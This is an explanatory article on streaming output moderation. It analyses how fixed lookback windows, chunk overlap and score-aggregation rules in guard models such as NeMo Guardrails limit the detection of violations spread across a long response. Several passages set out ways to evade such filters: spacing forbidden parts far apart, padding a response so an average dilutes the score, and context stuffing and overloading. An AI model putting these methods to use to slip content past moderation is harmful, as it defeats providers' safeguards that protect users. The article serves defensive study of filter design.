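# Fixed context windows in output moderation: how lookback length limits the detection of violations spread across a whole response

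## Why output classifiers read a response in pieces

Output moderation means checking a language model's response against a content policy before, while or after the user sees it. Chatbot providers use it as a second safeguard, in addition to training the model to refuse harmful requests. The check is usually done by a guard model, a separate classifier that labels a prompt or a response as safe or unsafe. Many guard models were trained on finished texts, but chat products display a response while the model is still writing it. A filter that has to intervene in time can therefore check only what has been written so far, and many filters examine the response in short pieces. This can work well for a violation that fits into one sentence, but works much less well for one that builds up over several pages.

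### Generation and streaming

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the user's prompt, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation with the longer text. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) write this in *SentGuard* as $y_t \sim p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})$, where the token $y_t$ at position $t$ depends on the prompt $x$ and all earlier response tokens $y_{<t}$. The process ends at some position $T$. The prefix is the part of the response generated so far, and a filter can't read past it because the rest does not exist yet.

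Streaming means sending these tokens to the user as the model generates them. Without it, according to OpenAI's *Streaming API responses*, the service generates the entire output first and returns it in a single reply. Microsoft's *Performance and latency* notes that streaming doesn't shorten the request but makes it feel quicker, because the user can begin reading before the output is complete. The usual measure of this effect is time to first token, which NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* defines as the time from the user's query to the first token the model generates. For output moderation, it is more useful to measure the time to the first token the user can see, because a safety check may hold text back for some seconds after the model has produced it.

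### What a guard model does

*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) defines a guard model as a function that labels a text safe or unsafe. The text is the prompt alone when the guard model moderates input, and the user's query joined to the response when it moderates output. The query is needed because many answers are hard to interpret without it. For example, "about two hours" could answer a question about cooking or a harmful question.

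The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025), for example, describes a family of guard models, one version of which is itself a language model. It receives a description of the task, a list of forbidden categories, the dialogue and a required answer format, and it returns a label and the relevant category. For a response, it also outputs whether the chatbot refused the request. The categories range from violence and copyright violation to the disclosure of personally identifiable information. The labels are "safe", "unsafe" and "controversial", the last for content on which policies differ. An operator can count controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). According to Microsoft's *Content filtering* (2024), the Azure OpenAI service instead ran the text through several classification models, which graded hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on four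 levels of severity.

The Qwen Team also observed that the open guard models of the time could evaluate only complete responses. Operators can feed such a model an unfinished response as if it were complete. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) object in *From Judgment to Interference* that this creates a mismatch between training and use, because the classifier learned to judge complete meanings and so tends to react late, once enough of the response has accumulated to resemble its training examples. OpenAI similarly warns developers that partial outputs may be harder to evaluate.

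### Three schedules for checking

Yu and colleagues describe a filter by the list of positions at which it calls the guard model. A filter that checks only the complete response has one position in its list, $T$, while one that checks every token has $T$ positions. Other filters fall between these extremes by collecting a block of new tokens, called a chunk, and running a check whenever the chunk is full or a sentence ends.

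A classifier that runs once, after the response is complete, can use the whole response as evidence, but the provider has to decide what to do with the text in the meantime. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) describes two options. The provider can hold the response back until the check is done, or display it and accept an exposure window in which the user may read unsafe content. OpenAI's interface is an example of the first option. Developers can request moderation scores along with a response, but they receive the scores only when the full output is available, and OpenAI advises them to review the scores before showing anything to a user.

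OpenAI also delays some responses itself. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, it may delay the stream for a user whose requests look like potential policy violations. If the check fails, the user sees no tokens. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, ChatGPT users can also see delays on some requests in those two areas, and the notice does not by itself mean that they have broken a rule. If a provider streams a response before checking it, the user may have read all of it by the time the check finishes, and the provider can then only withdraw the text.

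When a classifier runs once per chunk, the user waits for one chunk instead of the whole response. *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes two modes. In the default, synchronous mode, the service holds one or more chunks and scans them before releasing them. In asynchronous mode, it sends every chunk immediately and scans in the background. If the scan finds a violation, the service blocks later chunks, but the user has already received the earlier ones. AWS says the synchronous mode is more accurate because every chunk is scanned before the user receives it. That explains why users are exposed to fewer violations, but it doesn't show that the classifier makes fewer mistakes.

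Microsoft offered the same choice and said its asynchronous filter signals a stop within roughly 1,000 characters of the offending content. In Microsoft's own sample, a user asks for the lyrics of a well-known song. The service sends the words token by token, and when the filter for protected material ends the stream, its report covers about 990 characters that the service has already sent. NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for adding such checks to an application, has a comparable setting, and NVIDIA also warns that objectionable text may reach the user before the error message does.

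Yu and colleagues' SentGuard checks a response while the model is still writing it. A buffer keeps the display one sentence behind the model. While the model writes the next sentence, the guard model checks the text up to the end of the previous one, and the user sees only sentences that have passed. As long as the guard model keeps pace, the user notices little delay beyond the wait for the first sentence.

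Some guard models classify a response after every token. *FreoStream* (2026) formally describes this setup. At each step, the guard model takes the query, the prefix and the newest token, and returns a label and an action (continue or block). This adds little delay for the user, and the response can be stopped almost as soon as a violation is complete. Yu and colleagues argue that single tokens carry too little meaning for stable decisions and that so many calls are wasteful. The waste is worst when a classifier must reprocess the whole prefix at each step, but token-level guard models avoid this by keeping the results of earlier steps. To prevent premature alarms, developers commonly require more than one unsafe prediction. Kavumba and colleagues, for example, count a response as unsafe only after two consecutive unsafe predictions, a rule they took from the streaming version of Qwen3Guard.

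To illustrate the scale with invented numbers, suppose a model produces its first token after 0.4 seconds and then writes 50 tokens per second. The response is 1,000 tokens long, and a forbidden sentence ends at token 450. Checking a chunk or the whole response takes 0.2 seconds, while checking a single token takes 0.01 seconds. The classifier catches the sentence at its first opportunity.

| Schedule | Number of checks for a full response | First visible token if the filter holds text back | Tokens on screen when the verdict arrives if the filter shows text at once |
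|---|---|---|---|
| Once, after the end | 1 | 20.6 s | 1,000 |
| Every 100 tokens | 10 | 2.6 s | 510 |
| Every token | 1,000 | 0.4 s | 450 |

The check in the last row has to be short. If each token were held for a 0.2-second check, the stream would slow to five tokens per second and the response would take more than three minutes.

The schedule determines when the classifier runs, but not how much text it reads each time. SentGuard checks at sentence boundaries and reads the whole prefix every time. Another filter could check at the same points and read only the newest sentence. These filters differ in their lookback, the number of earlier response tokens that the classifier can use when it judges a given token.

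### Recall, false positives and F1

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 responses, of which 100 are unsafe, and a guard model flags 80 of the unsafe responses and 45 of the safe ones. Its unsafe recall, the share of unsafe responses that it flags, is 80%. Its false positive rate, the share of safe responses that it flags, is 45 out of 900, or 5%. Of its 125 flags 80 are correct, a precision of 64%. The F1 score combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean:

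$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.64 \times 0.80}{0.64 + 0.80} \approx 0.71$$

F1 depends on the mix of safe and unsafe responses in the test set. With 500 of each, the same recall and false positive rate would give an F1 of about 0.86, so F1 scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare.

Streaming adds a complication, since a filter now delivers many verdicts on one response. The evaluation in *NExT-Guard* (2026) follows a simple rule: a response counts as unsafe if the filter triggers at any time. Each further check is then another chance to catch a violation and also another chance of a false alarm. If a filter checked a safe response 20 times, with an independent 1% risk of error each time, it would wrongly flag about 18% of safe responses. Successive checks on overlapping text are not independent, so the real figure should usually be lower, but the effect is not merely theoretical. Yu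 and colleagues tested WildGuard-7B and Qwen3Guard-8B, two guard models made for complete responses, on their own benchmark, StreamSafe. On finished responses both reached an F1 above 95%. On growing prefixes, each flagged about 45% of the safe responses at one point or another. (F1 does not reveal a false positive rate by itself, so the comparison is a rough one.)

Timing matters as well. Kavumba and colleagues count the first alarm on an unsafe response as on time if it comes by the end of the sentence that annotators marked as unsafe, late if it comes afterwards, and missed if it never comes. Their 8B model (8 billion parameters) was on time for 92.6% of 813 unsafe responses, late for 2.5% and missed 4.9%. SentGuard's developers report that it detects 90.5% of unsafe cases within two sentences, at a false positive rate of 7.41%. These are good results for the violations in these benchmarks,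 but such violations hardly test a short lookback. In the set that Kavumba and colleagues used, the marked sentence is the first one in 91% of the responses, and in SentGuard's test two sentences are generally enough for detection.

### A violation in three places

A harmless example brings out the kind of case that such tests leave aside. A user asks a chatbot for a long history of a city choir. Around token 50 the response mentions a singer called Marta. Around token 500 it adds that she works at the city hospital, and around token 950 that she lives on Mill Lane. Marta is a private person. The provider's policy permits each of these details alone and forbids a response that identifies her, and only all three together do so. (The policy is an invented one, and more permissive than Qwen3Guard's category for personal information, which lists names and addresses among the things a response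 may not disclose without authorization.)

A classifier that reads the complete response sees all three details together. One that reads each 100-token chunk by itself sees the name, the hospital and the street in three separate checks, and "safe" is the correct label for every chunk. Checking more often would not help, because each check would still lack the earlier text. The classifier needs a lookback of about 900 tokens to see the name when the street appears. With that lookback, and a filter that holds back new text until the check is done, the provider can still prevent the harm, because the user has read only two of the details and those two do not identify anyone.

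Such a response may never reach the training data. Li and colleagues kept a harmful response in their data set only if a language model had labelled at least one of its sentences harmful. The choir history has no harmful sentence, so they would have dropped it.

A classifier can often enforce a ban on certain insults with a few words of context, but it needs nearly the whole response to enforce the rule that protects Marta. How much of a response must a classifier keep in context to enforce a given policy, and how much does keeping it increase computation and waiting time and reduce accuracy?

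## How a fixed window moves along a response and reaches a verdict

NVIDIA publishes the settings and buffering procedure of NeMo Guardrails, so readers can calculate which parts of a response its classifier reads together. The same calculation applies, with different numbers, to any filter that reads a fixed amount of text at a time.

### NeMo Guardrails step by step

The toolkit calls its checks "rails". An output rail can be a guard model, a detector for personal data or any other test that accepts or blocks a piece of text. According to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, three settings control what a rail reads during streaming and when it reads it:

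- `chunk_size` is the number of new tokens that the toolkit collects before it runs the rails. The default is 200.
- `context_size` is the number of earlier tokens that it places in front of the new ones. The default is 50.
- `stream_first` determines whether the user receives the new tokens before the check (true, the default) or only after they have passed it (false).

With the defaults, the toolkit collects tokens 1 to 200 and runs the rails on them. It keeps the last 50, waits for 200 new tokens and runs the rails on all 250, that is, on tokens 151 to 400. It continues in this way until the model stops writing, and then checks whatever remains in the buffer. If the choir history is 1,000 tokens long, it goes through five checks:

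| Check | New tokens | Tokens the rails read | Detail about Marta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–200 | 1–200 | her name (token 50) |
| 2 | 201–400 | 151–400 | none |
| 3 | 401–600 | 351–600 | the hospital (token 500) |
| 4 | 601–800 | 551–800 | none |
| 5 | 801–1,000 | 751–1,000 | Mill Lane (token 950) |

Here, the chunk and the stride are both 200 tokens long, and every window after the first is 250. In the documented procedure, each check passes only 50 tokens on to the next. The third check covers a sentence about a woman who works at the city hospital, but her name dropped out of the buffer two checks earlier.

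If any rail blocks the text, the toolkit ends the stream and sends an error message instead of further tokens. In the default mode, the user has already received the 200 new tokens by then, and NVIDIA leaves it to the application developer to deal with the text on the screen. In English, 200 tokens are roughly 150 words, enough for a complete set of short instructions.

NVIDIA describes the default mode in two slightly different ways. In a diagram in the configuration guide, the toolkit delivers new tokens once the buffer is full, whereas in the blog post, each token goes to the user as the model generates it, while the buffer fills. Both versions display the tokens before checking them, but in the diagram's version the user must wait for the buffer to fill, which takes four seconds if the model writes 50 tokens per second.

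The default is attractive because it is fast. NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* reports a mean time to first token of 0.55 with the default settings and 3.68 with streaming disabled (presumably in seconds). This is the vendor's own measurement, and it compares streaming with no streaming, so it doesn't isolate the delay from setting `stream_first` to false.

Two details in NVIDIA's reference pages can cause confusion. The class that implements the buffer, documented in NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.rails.llm.buffer*, has its own defaults of 10 new tokens and 5 carried over, which should matter only to a developer who creates the buffer directly, without the usual configuration. NVIDIA's *nemo_microservices.types.shared.output_rails_streaming_config* defines `chunk_size` as the size of the token block on which the rails run, which could mean 200 tokens in total, 50 old and 150 new. The calculations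 below follow the diagram in the configuration guide, which shows 50 old and 200 new tokens.

### How far apart two passages can be

Let $c$ be the chunk size and $k$ the number of tokens carried over. Suppose that a violation consists of two tokens, and that the later one comes $d$ tokens after the earlier one. The later token is the $r$-th new token of its chunk, where $r$ can be anything from 1 to $c$. When the rails run on this chunk, the window contains the $r-1$ tokens that precede it in the same chunk, plus $k$ tokens from the chunk before. The token therefore has a lookback of $k+r-1$, and the two tokens share a window if

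$$d \le k + r - 1.$$

For a distance of at most $k$, this holds wherever the chunk boundary falls. For a distance of $c+k$ or more it never holds, because even the last token of a chunk has a lookback of only $c+k-1$. Between these limits it holds for $c+k-d$ of the $c$ possible positions, so the share of alignments in which the tokens meet in one window is

$$P(d) = \frac{c+k-d}{c} \qquad (k \le d \le c+k).$$

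If both tokens have been generated but the current window doesn't contain them both, the next window won't either, because it starts later.

With the default settings, two tokens always share a window if they are at most 50 apart. At a distance of 100 they do so in 75% of alignments, at 150 in half of them and at 200 in a quarter. From 250 onwards they never do. Tokens 150 and 201 are only 51 apart, but a chunk boundary lies between them and the second window starts at token 151, so no check ever reads both. Tokens 151 and 400 are 249 apart and share a window. (The opening of a response is a favourable exception, since the first 200 tokens all lie in the same window.)

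These percentages are probabilities only if passages fall at random relative to the chunk boundaries, which is a fair assumption for an ordinary response. A user can get around the filter without knowing where the boundaries are by asking for a long answer in which the relevant parts are more than 250 tokens apart.

Most violations consist of phrases or sentences. For these, $d$ runs from the first token that the classifier needs in the earlier passage to the last token that it needs in the later one. With three or more passages, only the outermost two determine $d$, because a window that contains both also contains everything in between. Marta's name and street are 900 tokens apart, much too far for the default window to contain both.

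NVIDIA's guide also suggests a configuration for low latency and one for safety. They differ considerably in reach:

| Configuration | New tokens | Carried over | Always together up to | Together in half of alignments | Never together from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low latency | 50 | 20 | 20 | 45 | 70 |
| Default | 200 | 50 | 50 | 150 | 250 |
| Safety first | 300 | 75 | 75 | 225 | 375 |

All distances are in tokens. The safety-first configuration also holds text back until it has passed the check, which prevents a lot of exposure. But its window still covers only about one long paragraph or two short ones.

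The figures follow from the documented procedure, and nobody measured them on a running system. They are upper limits on detection, because a classifier that reads both passages together can still misjudge them.

### What NVIDIA's claim can mean

NVIDIA states that the buffer "enables detection of violations spanning multiple chunks" and gives multi-part content moderation as an example. The blog post reports no test of this, so it remains a vendor's claim about the design. The calculation supports the claim in a narrow sense. The carried-over text comes from the end of the previous chunk, so a window can join material from two neighbouring chunks if the earlier material lies within 50 tokens of the boundary, but it can't join material from three.

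The guide gives a more modest reason for the overlap: a sentence may span two chunks, and the rail should be able to evaluate it whole. The overlap guarantees this for sentences of up to 51 tokens. A 100-token sentence, which is unusual in conversation but common in legal prose, appears whole in about 75% of alignments.

NVIDIA warns that chunks of 128 tokens risk missing violations across chunks, and recommends 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need more context. By the formula, raising `chunk_size` does improve the odds that two separated passages share a window. With 50 tokens carried over, passages 100 tokens apart share a window in 61% of alignments if chunks have 128 tokens, and in 80% if they have 256. But the guaranteed distance is 50 tokens in both cases because it depends only on $k$, so a developer who wants to extend it has to raise `context_size`.

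No value of `context_size` is enough for every policy. Frost (2026), in *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, argues this for simple text patterns, where a match is unambiguous. Suppose a rule forbids an opening phrase and a closing phrase on the same line, with anything in between. Whatever overlap the developer chooses, a line can have more text than that between the two phrases, so they end up in separate chunks and no window holds both. A longer overlap only increases the amount of text needed to separate them. The problem disappears only if the overlap is as long as the longest response the model can write, and the filter then rereads everything at every check.

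### Sliding windows with an adjustable stride

NeMo's buffer is a special case of a general scheme. *Chunking Strategies*, a survey of ways to divide data for AI systems whose full title is *Chunking Strategies for Multimodal AI Systems* (2025), describes it with a window size $K$ and a stride $S$. The $i$-th window starts at token $(i-1)S+1$ and neighbouring windows overlap by $K-S$ tokens. For a text of $N$ tokens that is at least one window long, the number of windows is

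$$n = \left\lceil \frac{N-K}{S} \right\rceil + 1,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up, so that a shorter last window counts as well. If the stride equals the window size, there is no overlap. If it is larger, the classifier skips some tokens altogether. In this notation NeMo's defaults are $K=250$ and $S=200$, except that its first window is shorter.

By the same reach formula, two tokens a distance $d$ apart always share a window if $d \le K-S$, never share one if $d \ge K$, and share one in a fraction $(K-d)/S$ of alignments in between. According to the survey, a stride of three quarters of the window is a common choice that balances redundancy with efficiency. With that stride, the classifier is certain to read two passages together only if they are within a quarter of a window of each other.

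*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, applies the scheme to long texts. HaloGuard 1.0 is an input guard, which classifies a user's prompt before the chatbot receives it. This release does not moderate responses or streams, so its window moves over a text that is already complete, and no reader is waiting for the next sentence. The window still covers the text in the same way as it would a response, and the report is unusually explicit about why a guard model needs one.

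The developers trained the model on inputs of up to 1,200 tokens, but real inputs can be much longer because users paste in documents and conversations accumulate. The simplest remedy is truncation, or cutting the text to the permitted length. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes two attacks that exploit truncation. In context stuffing, the attacker puts harmless filler before the harmful request so that the request falls beyond the cut. In context overloading, the attacker spreads the request across a long text so that each part looks safe when a classifier reads it on its own.

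HaloGuard 1.0 instead divides the whole input into overlapping windows and classifies each one independently. One suggested setting is a window of 1,024 tokens with a stride of 512. Because the stride is not part of the model, an operator can change it later without retraining. For an input of 10,000 tokens, the formulas give the following picture:

| Stride (window of 1,024 tokens) | Number of windows | Passages always together up to |
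|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 10 | 0 tokens apart |
| 512 | 19 | 512 tokens apart |
| 256 | 37 | 768 tokens apart |
| 1 | 8,977 | 1,023 tokens apart |

A smaller stride can make it certain, rather than just probable, that two nearby passages appear in the same window, but it requires more calls to the classifier. Passages 1,024 or more tokens apart can appear together only in a longer window, whatever the stride. *HaloGuard 1.0* also mentions a window of 4,096 tokens with a stride of 2,048, which takes about four passes for the same input. That window is more than three times as long as any input used to train the model, so the model may not classify well at that length even if the passages fit.

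According to the report, its sliding window, intended mainly for asynchronous monitoring, should catch both attacks. The reasoning is sound for context stuffing, where the harmful request is intact somewhere in the input. The windows leave no gaps, so with enough overlap one of them contains the whole request. For context overloading, the reasoning holds only if the parts are close enough together to fit in one window. If the attacker spaces them further apart, each window looks safe in isolation, which is how the report defines the attack. The report's statement that an adversary must now produce content that survives analysis window by window is close to an admission of this limit. The report bases the claimed benefit on the design and gives no measurement with it.

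### From many scores to one verdict

After the last window, the filter has one score per window, $s_1, \dots, s_n$, and the operator needs a single decision about the response. HaloGuard 1.0 flags the whole input if any window is unsafe. NeMo Guardrails does the same in effect, because any blocked chunk ends the stream. A developer can also run several rails in parallel, such as rails for unsafe content, personal data and invented facts, and any of them can block.

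Comparing the highest score with a threshold gives the same verdict as the any-window rule at the same threshold. For example, the highest score exceeds 0.5 exactly when at least one score does. Storing the highest score instead of a yes or no lets an operator rank responses for human review or choose a different threshold later.

Averaging the scores makes the verdict less sensitive to a single mistake, but also to a short violation. If one window scores 0.95 and the other nine score 0.05, the average is 0.14. If the response had only two windows, one scoring 0.95 and the other 0.05, the average would be 0.50. The same sentence can therefore get a short response blocked but not a long one, and a user can exploit this by asking for more text. Averaging works better when a response contains faint signs of a problem throughout but no single window crosses the threshold.

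Requiring two flags in a row suits classifiers that judge every token, because a harmful sentence normally produces a series of unsafe predictions. It works badly with wide strides. With NeMo's default settings, only the last 50 tokens of each 200-token chunk appear in two windows. A forbidden sentence of 20 tokens falls entirely within this overlap in 31 of 200 alignments, or about 16%. In the other 84%, at most one window contains the whole sentence, so the rule could miss it even if the classifier made no mistakes. The rule is more reasonable with a stride of half a window, because every token except those at the two ends of the text appears in two windows.

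The invented scores below show how the rules differ. The highest-score and two-in-a-row rules use a threshold of 0.5, and the average rule uses 0.3.

| Scores of ten windows | Highest score | Average | Two in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation in one window (0.95 once, otherwise 0.05) | flagged | missed (0.14) | missed |
| Violation in an overlap (0.95 in two neighbouring windows, otherwise 0.05) | flagged | missed (0.23) | flagged |
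| Faint signs throughout (0.40 everywhere) | missed | flagged (0.40) | missed |
| Safe response with one classifier error (0.60 once, otherwise 0.05) | false alarm | passed (0.105) | passed |
| The choir history (0.05 everywhere) | missed | missed | missed |

An operator could catch the short violation by lowering the threshold for the average to 0.14, but that would also flag safe responses with two classifier errors, which average 0.16.

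Changing the rule cannot help with the last row. In a second choir history, the name, the hospital and the street could belong to three different people, so that the response would identify nobody. A classifier that judges every window correctly would give low scores throughout, as it does for Marta. Each rule then receives the same list of scores for a response that breaks the policy and for one that doesn't, so it has to return the same verdict for both. The information needed to tell them apart was lost when the filter reduced each window to a score.

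### Verdicts that nobody can withdraw

All of these rules assume that the filter has every score before it decides. In a stream, it has to decide after each window. Frost calls a block "absorbing", meaning that the verdict stays the same for the rest of the stream, because the filter withholds the chunk that completed the violation and sends the user nothing further. The provider can't undo a release either, because the user has already received the text.

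Frost's filter decides on the text that exists and ignores possible continuations. In a small example from Frost, the policy blocks a response once it contains both "color" and "shape" as whole words. If the stream begins with "color", the first condition is met for the moment, but it fails again if the next chunk starts with an "s" and the word becomes "colors". Later the response does contain "color" as a separate word, and then a chunk arrives that ends in "shape". The filter withholds that chunk, although the next letter could have been an "s" that would have made the response acceptable. For a guard model, the missing text may be a whole sentence. A response may begin with the text of a fraudulent email and explain 100 tokens later that it belongs to a training course for bank staff. If the first window ends before the explanation, the classifier may block the response even though it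 teaches fraud prevention.

Irreversible decisions also change how the rules behave. An average over all windows exists only when the response is complete. A streaming filter could use a running average instead, but the outcome would then depend on where the violation is. A score of 0.95 in the first window gives a running average of 0.95 and stops the response at once. The same score in the tenth window, after nine scores of 0.05, gives 0.14 and passes. A rule that requires two flags in a row acts late in a stream. Unless the filter holds back an additional chunk, the user has already received the text that caused the first flag when the second arrives.

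The any-window rule fits streaming best because it doesn't need scores from later in the response and treats every position alike. Its main weakness, that false alarms accumulate, therefore matters more.

### How false alarms accumulate

Let $a$ be the probability that the classifier wrongly flags one window of a safe response. If errors in different windows are independent, the response passes only if all $n$ windows pass, which has a probability of $(1-a)^n$. The probability of at least one false alarm is therefore

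$$1-(1-a)^n.$$

With $a = 0.5\%$, the risk of a false alarm is 4.9% for a response of ten windows and 18.2% for one of forty. With NeMo's default settings, ten windows correspond to 2,000 tokens and forty to 8,000. The low-latency configuration uses 50-token chunks, so it reaches forty windows at 2,000 tokens. Switching to it for speed would therefore raise the risk for a 2,000-token response from 4.9% to 18.2%, assuming that the classifier is equally accurate on shorter windows. Running several rails in parallel also raises the risk, since three rails with an error rate of 0.5% each, run on ten windows, give thirty chances of an error and a combined risk of 14%.

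By the same formula, an operator who wants at most 1% of safe forty-window responses to trigger an alarm needs an error rate per window of about 0.025%, a twentieth of the rate in the example. Operators usually achieve this by raising the threshold, which also makes the classifier miss more real violations. The any-window rule therefore works less well on long responses, whether or not a violation fits into one window.

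If errors were independent, requiring two flags in a row would cut the risk of wrongly flagging a forty-window response from 18.2% to about 0.1%. But errors in neighbouring windows are least likely to be independent when the windows overlap, and with little overlap the rule misses most short violations.

Overlapping windows don't fit the formula's assumption of independence because they share text. *HaloGuard 1.0* gives "kill it in the market" as an example of harmless language that a guard model might mistake for violence. With a stride of half a window, this phrase appears in two neighbouring windows, and a classifier that wrongly flags it once will probably do so twice. The result is two flagged windows but only one wrongly flagged response. Halving the stride roughly doubles the number of windows, but not the number of misleading phrases in the text. Independence is a better approximation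 for NeMo's defaults, where only a fifth of each window is old text, than for a half-window stride.

Even windows that don't overlap can produce correlated errors, because a response usually stays on one topic. If a guard model is oversensitive to mentions of poisons, a long, legitimate history of toxicology may trigger it in many windows, while a history of choirs never does. The filter then flags a smaller share of safe responses than the formula predicts, but the errors repeatedly affect users with the same interests.

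Even without assuming that errors are independent, we can set limits on the risk for the whole response. If each of $n$ windows has the same error rate $a$, the risk is at least $a$, when all windows fail together, and at most $n \times a$, when no two do. For forty windows at 0.5%, the risk is between 0.5% and 20%, a range too wide to help much in choosing a threshold. Real windows also have different error rates. A window that begins in the middle of a quotation, without the sentence that introduces it, is more likely to look unsafe than one that contains both.

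Overlap between windows doesn't guarantee consistent verdicts. In Yu and colleagues' test, the prefixes grew with each check but shared nearly all their text from one check to the next, and the two guard models still raised many false alarms. The error rate for a single window doesn't determine a windowed filter's false positive rate on whole responses, so an operator has to measure that rate by running the filter on complete safe responses of the length that users request.

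## Violations that no single window contains

Since no rule for combining scores can catch the choir history, an operator might replace the classifier with a stricter one that flags any mention of a private person's name or street. This would block the choir history, but also many responses that the policy permits. Better training can't remove this trade-off as long as the filter judges each window separately.

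### Local policies

A window establishes a breach if, for a given query, every response containing the window's text breaches the policy. A policy is local, for windows of $K$ tokens, if every response that breaches it contains a stretch of at most $K$ tokens that establishes the breach. A ban on a certain insult is local if it has no exceptions, because nothing elsewhere in the response can make the insult acceptable. A filter may still split the insult at a chunk boundary, but if the chunks overlap enough, one of them will contain the whole insult.

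Formal language theory has a similar concept. A set of texts is strictly locally testable if one can decide whether a text belongs to it by checking every stretch of some fixed length against a list of allowed stretches.

A whole-response violation is a breach that no window establishes. Whichever window the classifier reads, some permitted response contains exactly the same text.

### Four versions of the choir history

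The proof needs only two details, so we drop the hospital and assume that Marta's name and street are enough to identify her. We consider four versions of the response, each 1,000 tokens long, that differ only around tokens 50 and 950. In each of those places, a version has either the detail or neutral words of the same length.

| Version | Around token 50 | Around token 950 | Under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
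| Neither | neutral words | neutral words | permitted |
| Name only | Marta's name | neutral words | permitted |
| Street only | neutral words | Mill Lane | permitted |
| Both | Marta's name | Mill Lane | forbidden |

The filter reads windows of 250 tokens, and the text between the two places is far longer than that, so no window overlaps both. Every window of the forbidden version, which has both details, therefore also occurs in a permitted version. A window that includes the name occurs at the same position in the name-only version, because these two versions differ only in the street. A window that includes the street occurs in the street-only version, and a window that includes neither occurs in all four.

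Every window of the forbidden version also occurs in at least one of the two permitted single-detail versions. If the filter flags the forbidden version under the any-window rule, it has flagged at least one of these windows, so it also flags a permitted version. The filter can therefore avoid a false alarm only by missing the violation.

The proof assumes only that the classifier gives the same verdict whenever it reads the same text. It holds for every stride, because it covers all possible windows and a real filter reads only some of them. It also holds if the classifier is told where in the response each window lies, since the matching windows have the same position. The proof fails once a window is long enough to contain both details.

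The argument also limits the filter's accuracy. In a test set with 100 such groups of four, each about a different person, a filter that catches 80 of the 100 forbidden versions also wrongly flags at least one of the two single-detail versions in each of those 80 groups. That is at least 80 of the 200 single-detail versions, or 40%. In general, an unsafe recall of $r$ on the forbidden versions implies a false positive rate of at least $r/2$ on the single-detail versions. Flagging responses at random would give a false positive rate of about $r$ for the same recall, so on these cases a windowed filter can at best halve the false alarms of random flagging.

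A filter reaches this optimum if it flags every name of a private person. It then flags all the forbidden versions and half of the single-detail versions. In effect, the operator has replaced the policy with a stricter, local one. Qwen3Guard's category for personal information is closer to this stricter rule. How much more content the stricter rule blocks depends on what users ask for. It may block very little on a mathematics tutoring service, but it would block much of the content in an archive of local newspapers.

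### Why adding up the scores is not enough

The proof applies to the any-window rule, but a filter that adds up the window scores can still detect the violation. Suppose the classifier gives 1 to a window with one of the details and 0 to every other window, and each detail appears in only one window. The four versions then total 0, 1, 1 and 2, so a threshold of 1.5 separates the forbidden version from the rest.

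But a total doesn't show which details went into it. A response that gives Marta's name in two distant places also reaches 2, although it never mentions her street. Giving the details different weights doesn't help. Let the name add $a$ to the total and the street $b$, and let the filter flag any response whose total reaches $t$. To pass a response with the name twice, the filter needs $2a < t$. To pass one with the street twice, it needs $2b < t$. Adding the two inequalities and dividing by two gives

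$$a + b < t,$$

so the filter also passes the response that gives both. Such repetition is hardly a rare case, since a history of a choir may well mention its best singer a dozen times.

A filter can solve the problem by storing one bit for the name and one for the street. Each bit is set to 1 when the detail first appears and stays at 1, so repetition has no effect. The filter blocks the response when both bits are 1. It needs a classifier that reports which detail it has found. A guard model that returns only "safe" or "unsafe" correctly labels the window with Marta's name as safe, but that label doesn't show that the name appeared, so the filter can't set the bit.

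### What different policies require a filter to remember

Rules that depend on a whole response are common in published policies. OpenAI (2025) has several in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. The version discussed here dates from 27 October 2025. OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 that December, according to *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). The Model Spec is mainly a guide to training, so output filters may not enforce its rules. A filter that did enforce these rules would need some memory of earlier text, and how much would depend on the rule.

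**Combinations of details.** If a policy forbids a response that contains all $m$ listed details, the filter has to track which ones have already appeared. There are $2^m$ possible sets, so $m$ bits are enough. Fewer bits are not enough, because any two different incomplete sets can lead to different verdicts later. For example, if the first set contains the street and the second doesn't, a continuation that adds only the details missing from the first set will complete it but leave the second without the street.

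In the original choir history, the filter needs three bits to track the name, the hospital and the street if Marta is the only person mentioned. With thirty singers, it needs three bits for each, or 90 in total. It also has to identify whom each sentence describes. When the response says that "she" lives on Mill Lane, her name may be outside the window.

OpenAI tells its models not to reveal confidential instructions in any form that "could enable reconstruction". Whether three hints let a reader reconstruct an instruction depends on all three. Nobody can list every possible hint in advance, so a filter for this rule may have to store the hints themselves. The same limits apply when a user tries to get a model to spread forbidden content across a long response.

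Copying is the typical example of a violation that depends on a running total. In an example from the Model Spec, a user asks for the lyrics of a song that is still under copyright. The model should decline to provide the full lyrics and can offer an analysis of the themes instead. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports in the post *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that Anthropic's published instructions for its Claude applications include a rule on the same subject.

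Unlike a ban on quoting any recognizable line of a song, a limit on the total amount quoted can be violated without any single window containing the violation. Suppose a policy allows a response to quote up to 90 words from a novel, and an essay quotes eight 20-word passages with 300 tokens between them. The essay quotes 160 words, but a 250-token window never contains parts of more than one passage, so each window could equally come from an essay with a single short quotation.

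The filter needs a counter with 92 possible values (0 to 90, and "over the limit") to enforce the limit, and these fit into seven bits. Adding up scores works well for this kind of policy, provided that each score is the number of newly copied words. If the policy counts a repeated passage only once, the filter must also remember which passages it has already counted.

Existing filters don't always report how much text they flagged. Microsoft's *Content filtering annotations* describes a service that returns only true or false for protected text, so a developer who gets three "true" results can't tell whether the response copied 30 words or 300. For passages that lack support in the source material, the service can return start and end positions, which a developer could use to add up the passages' lengths.

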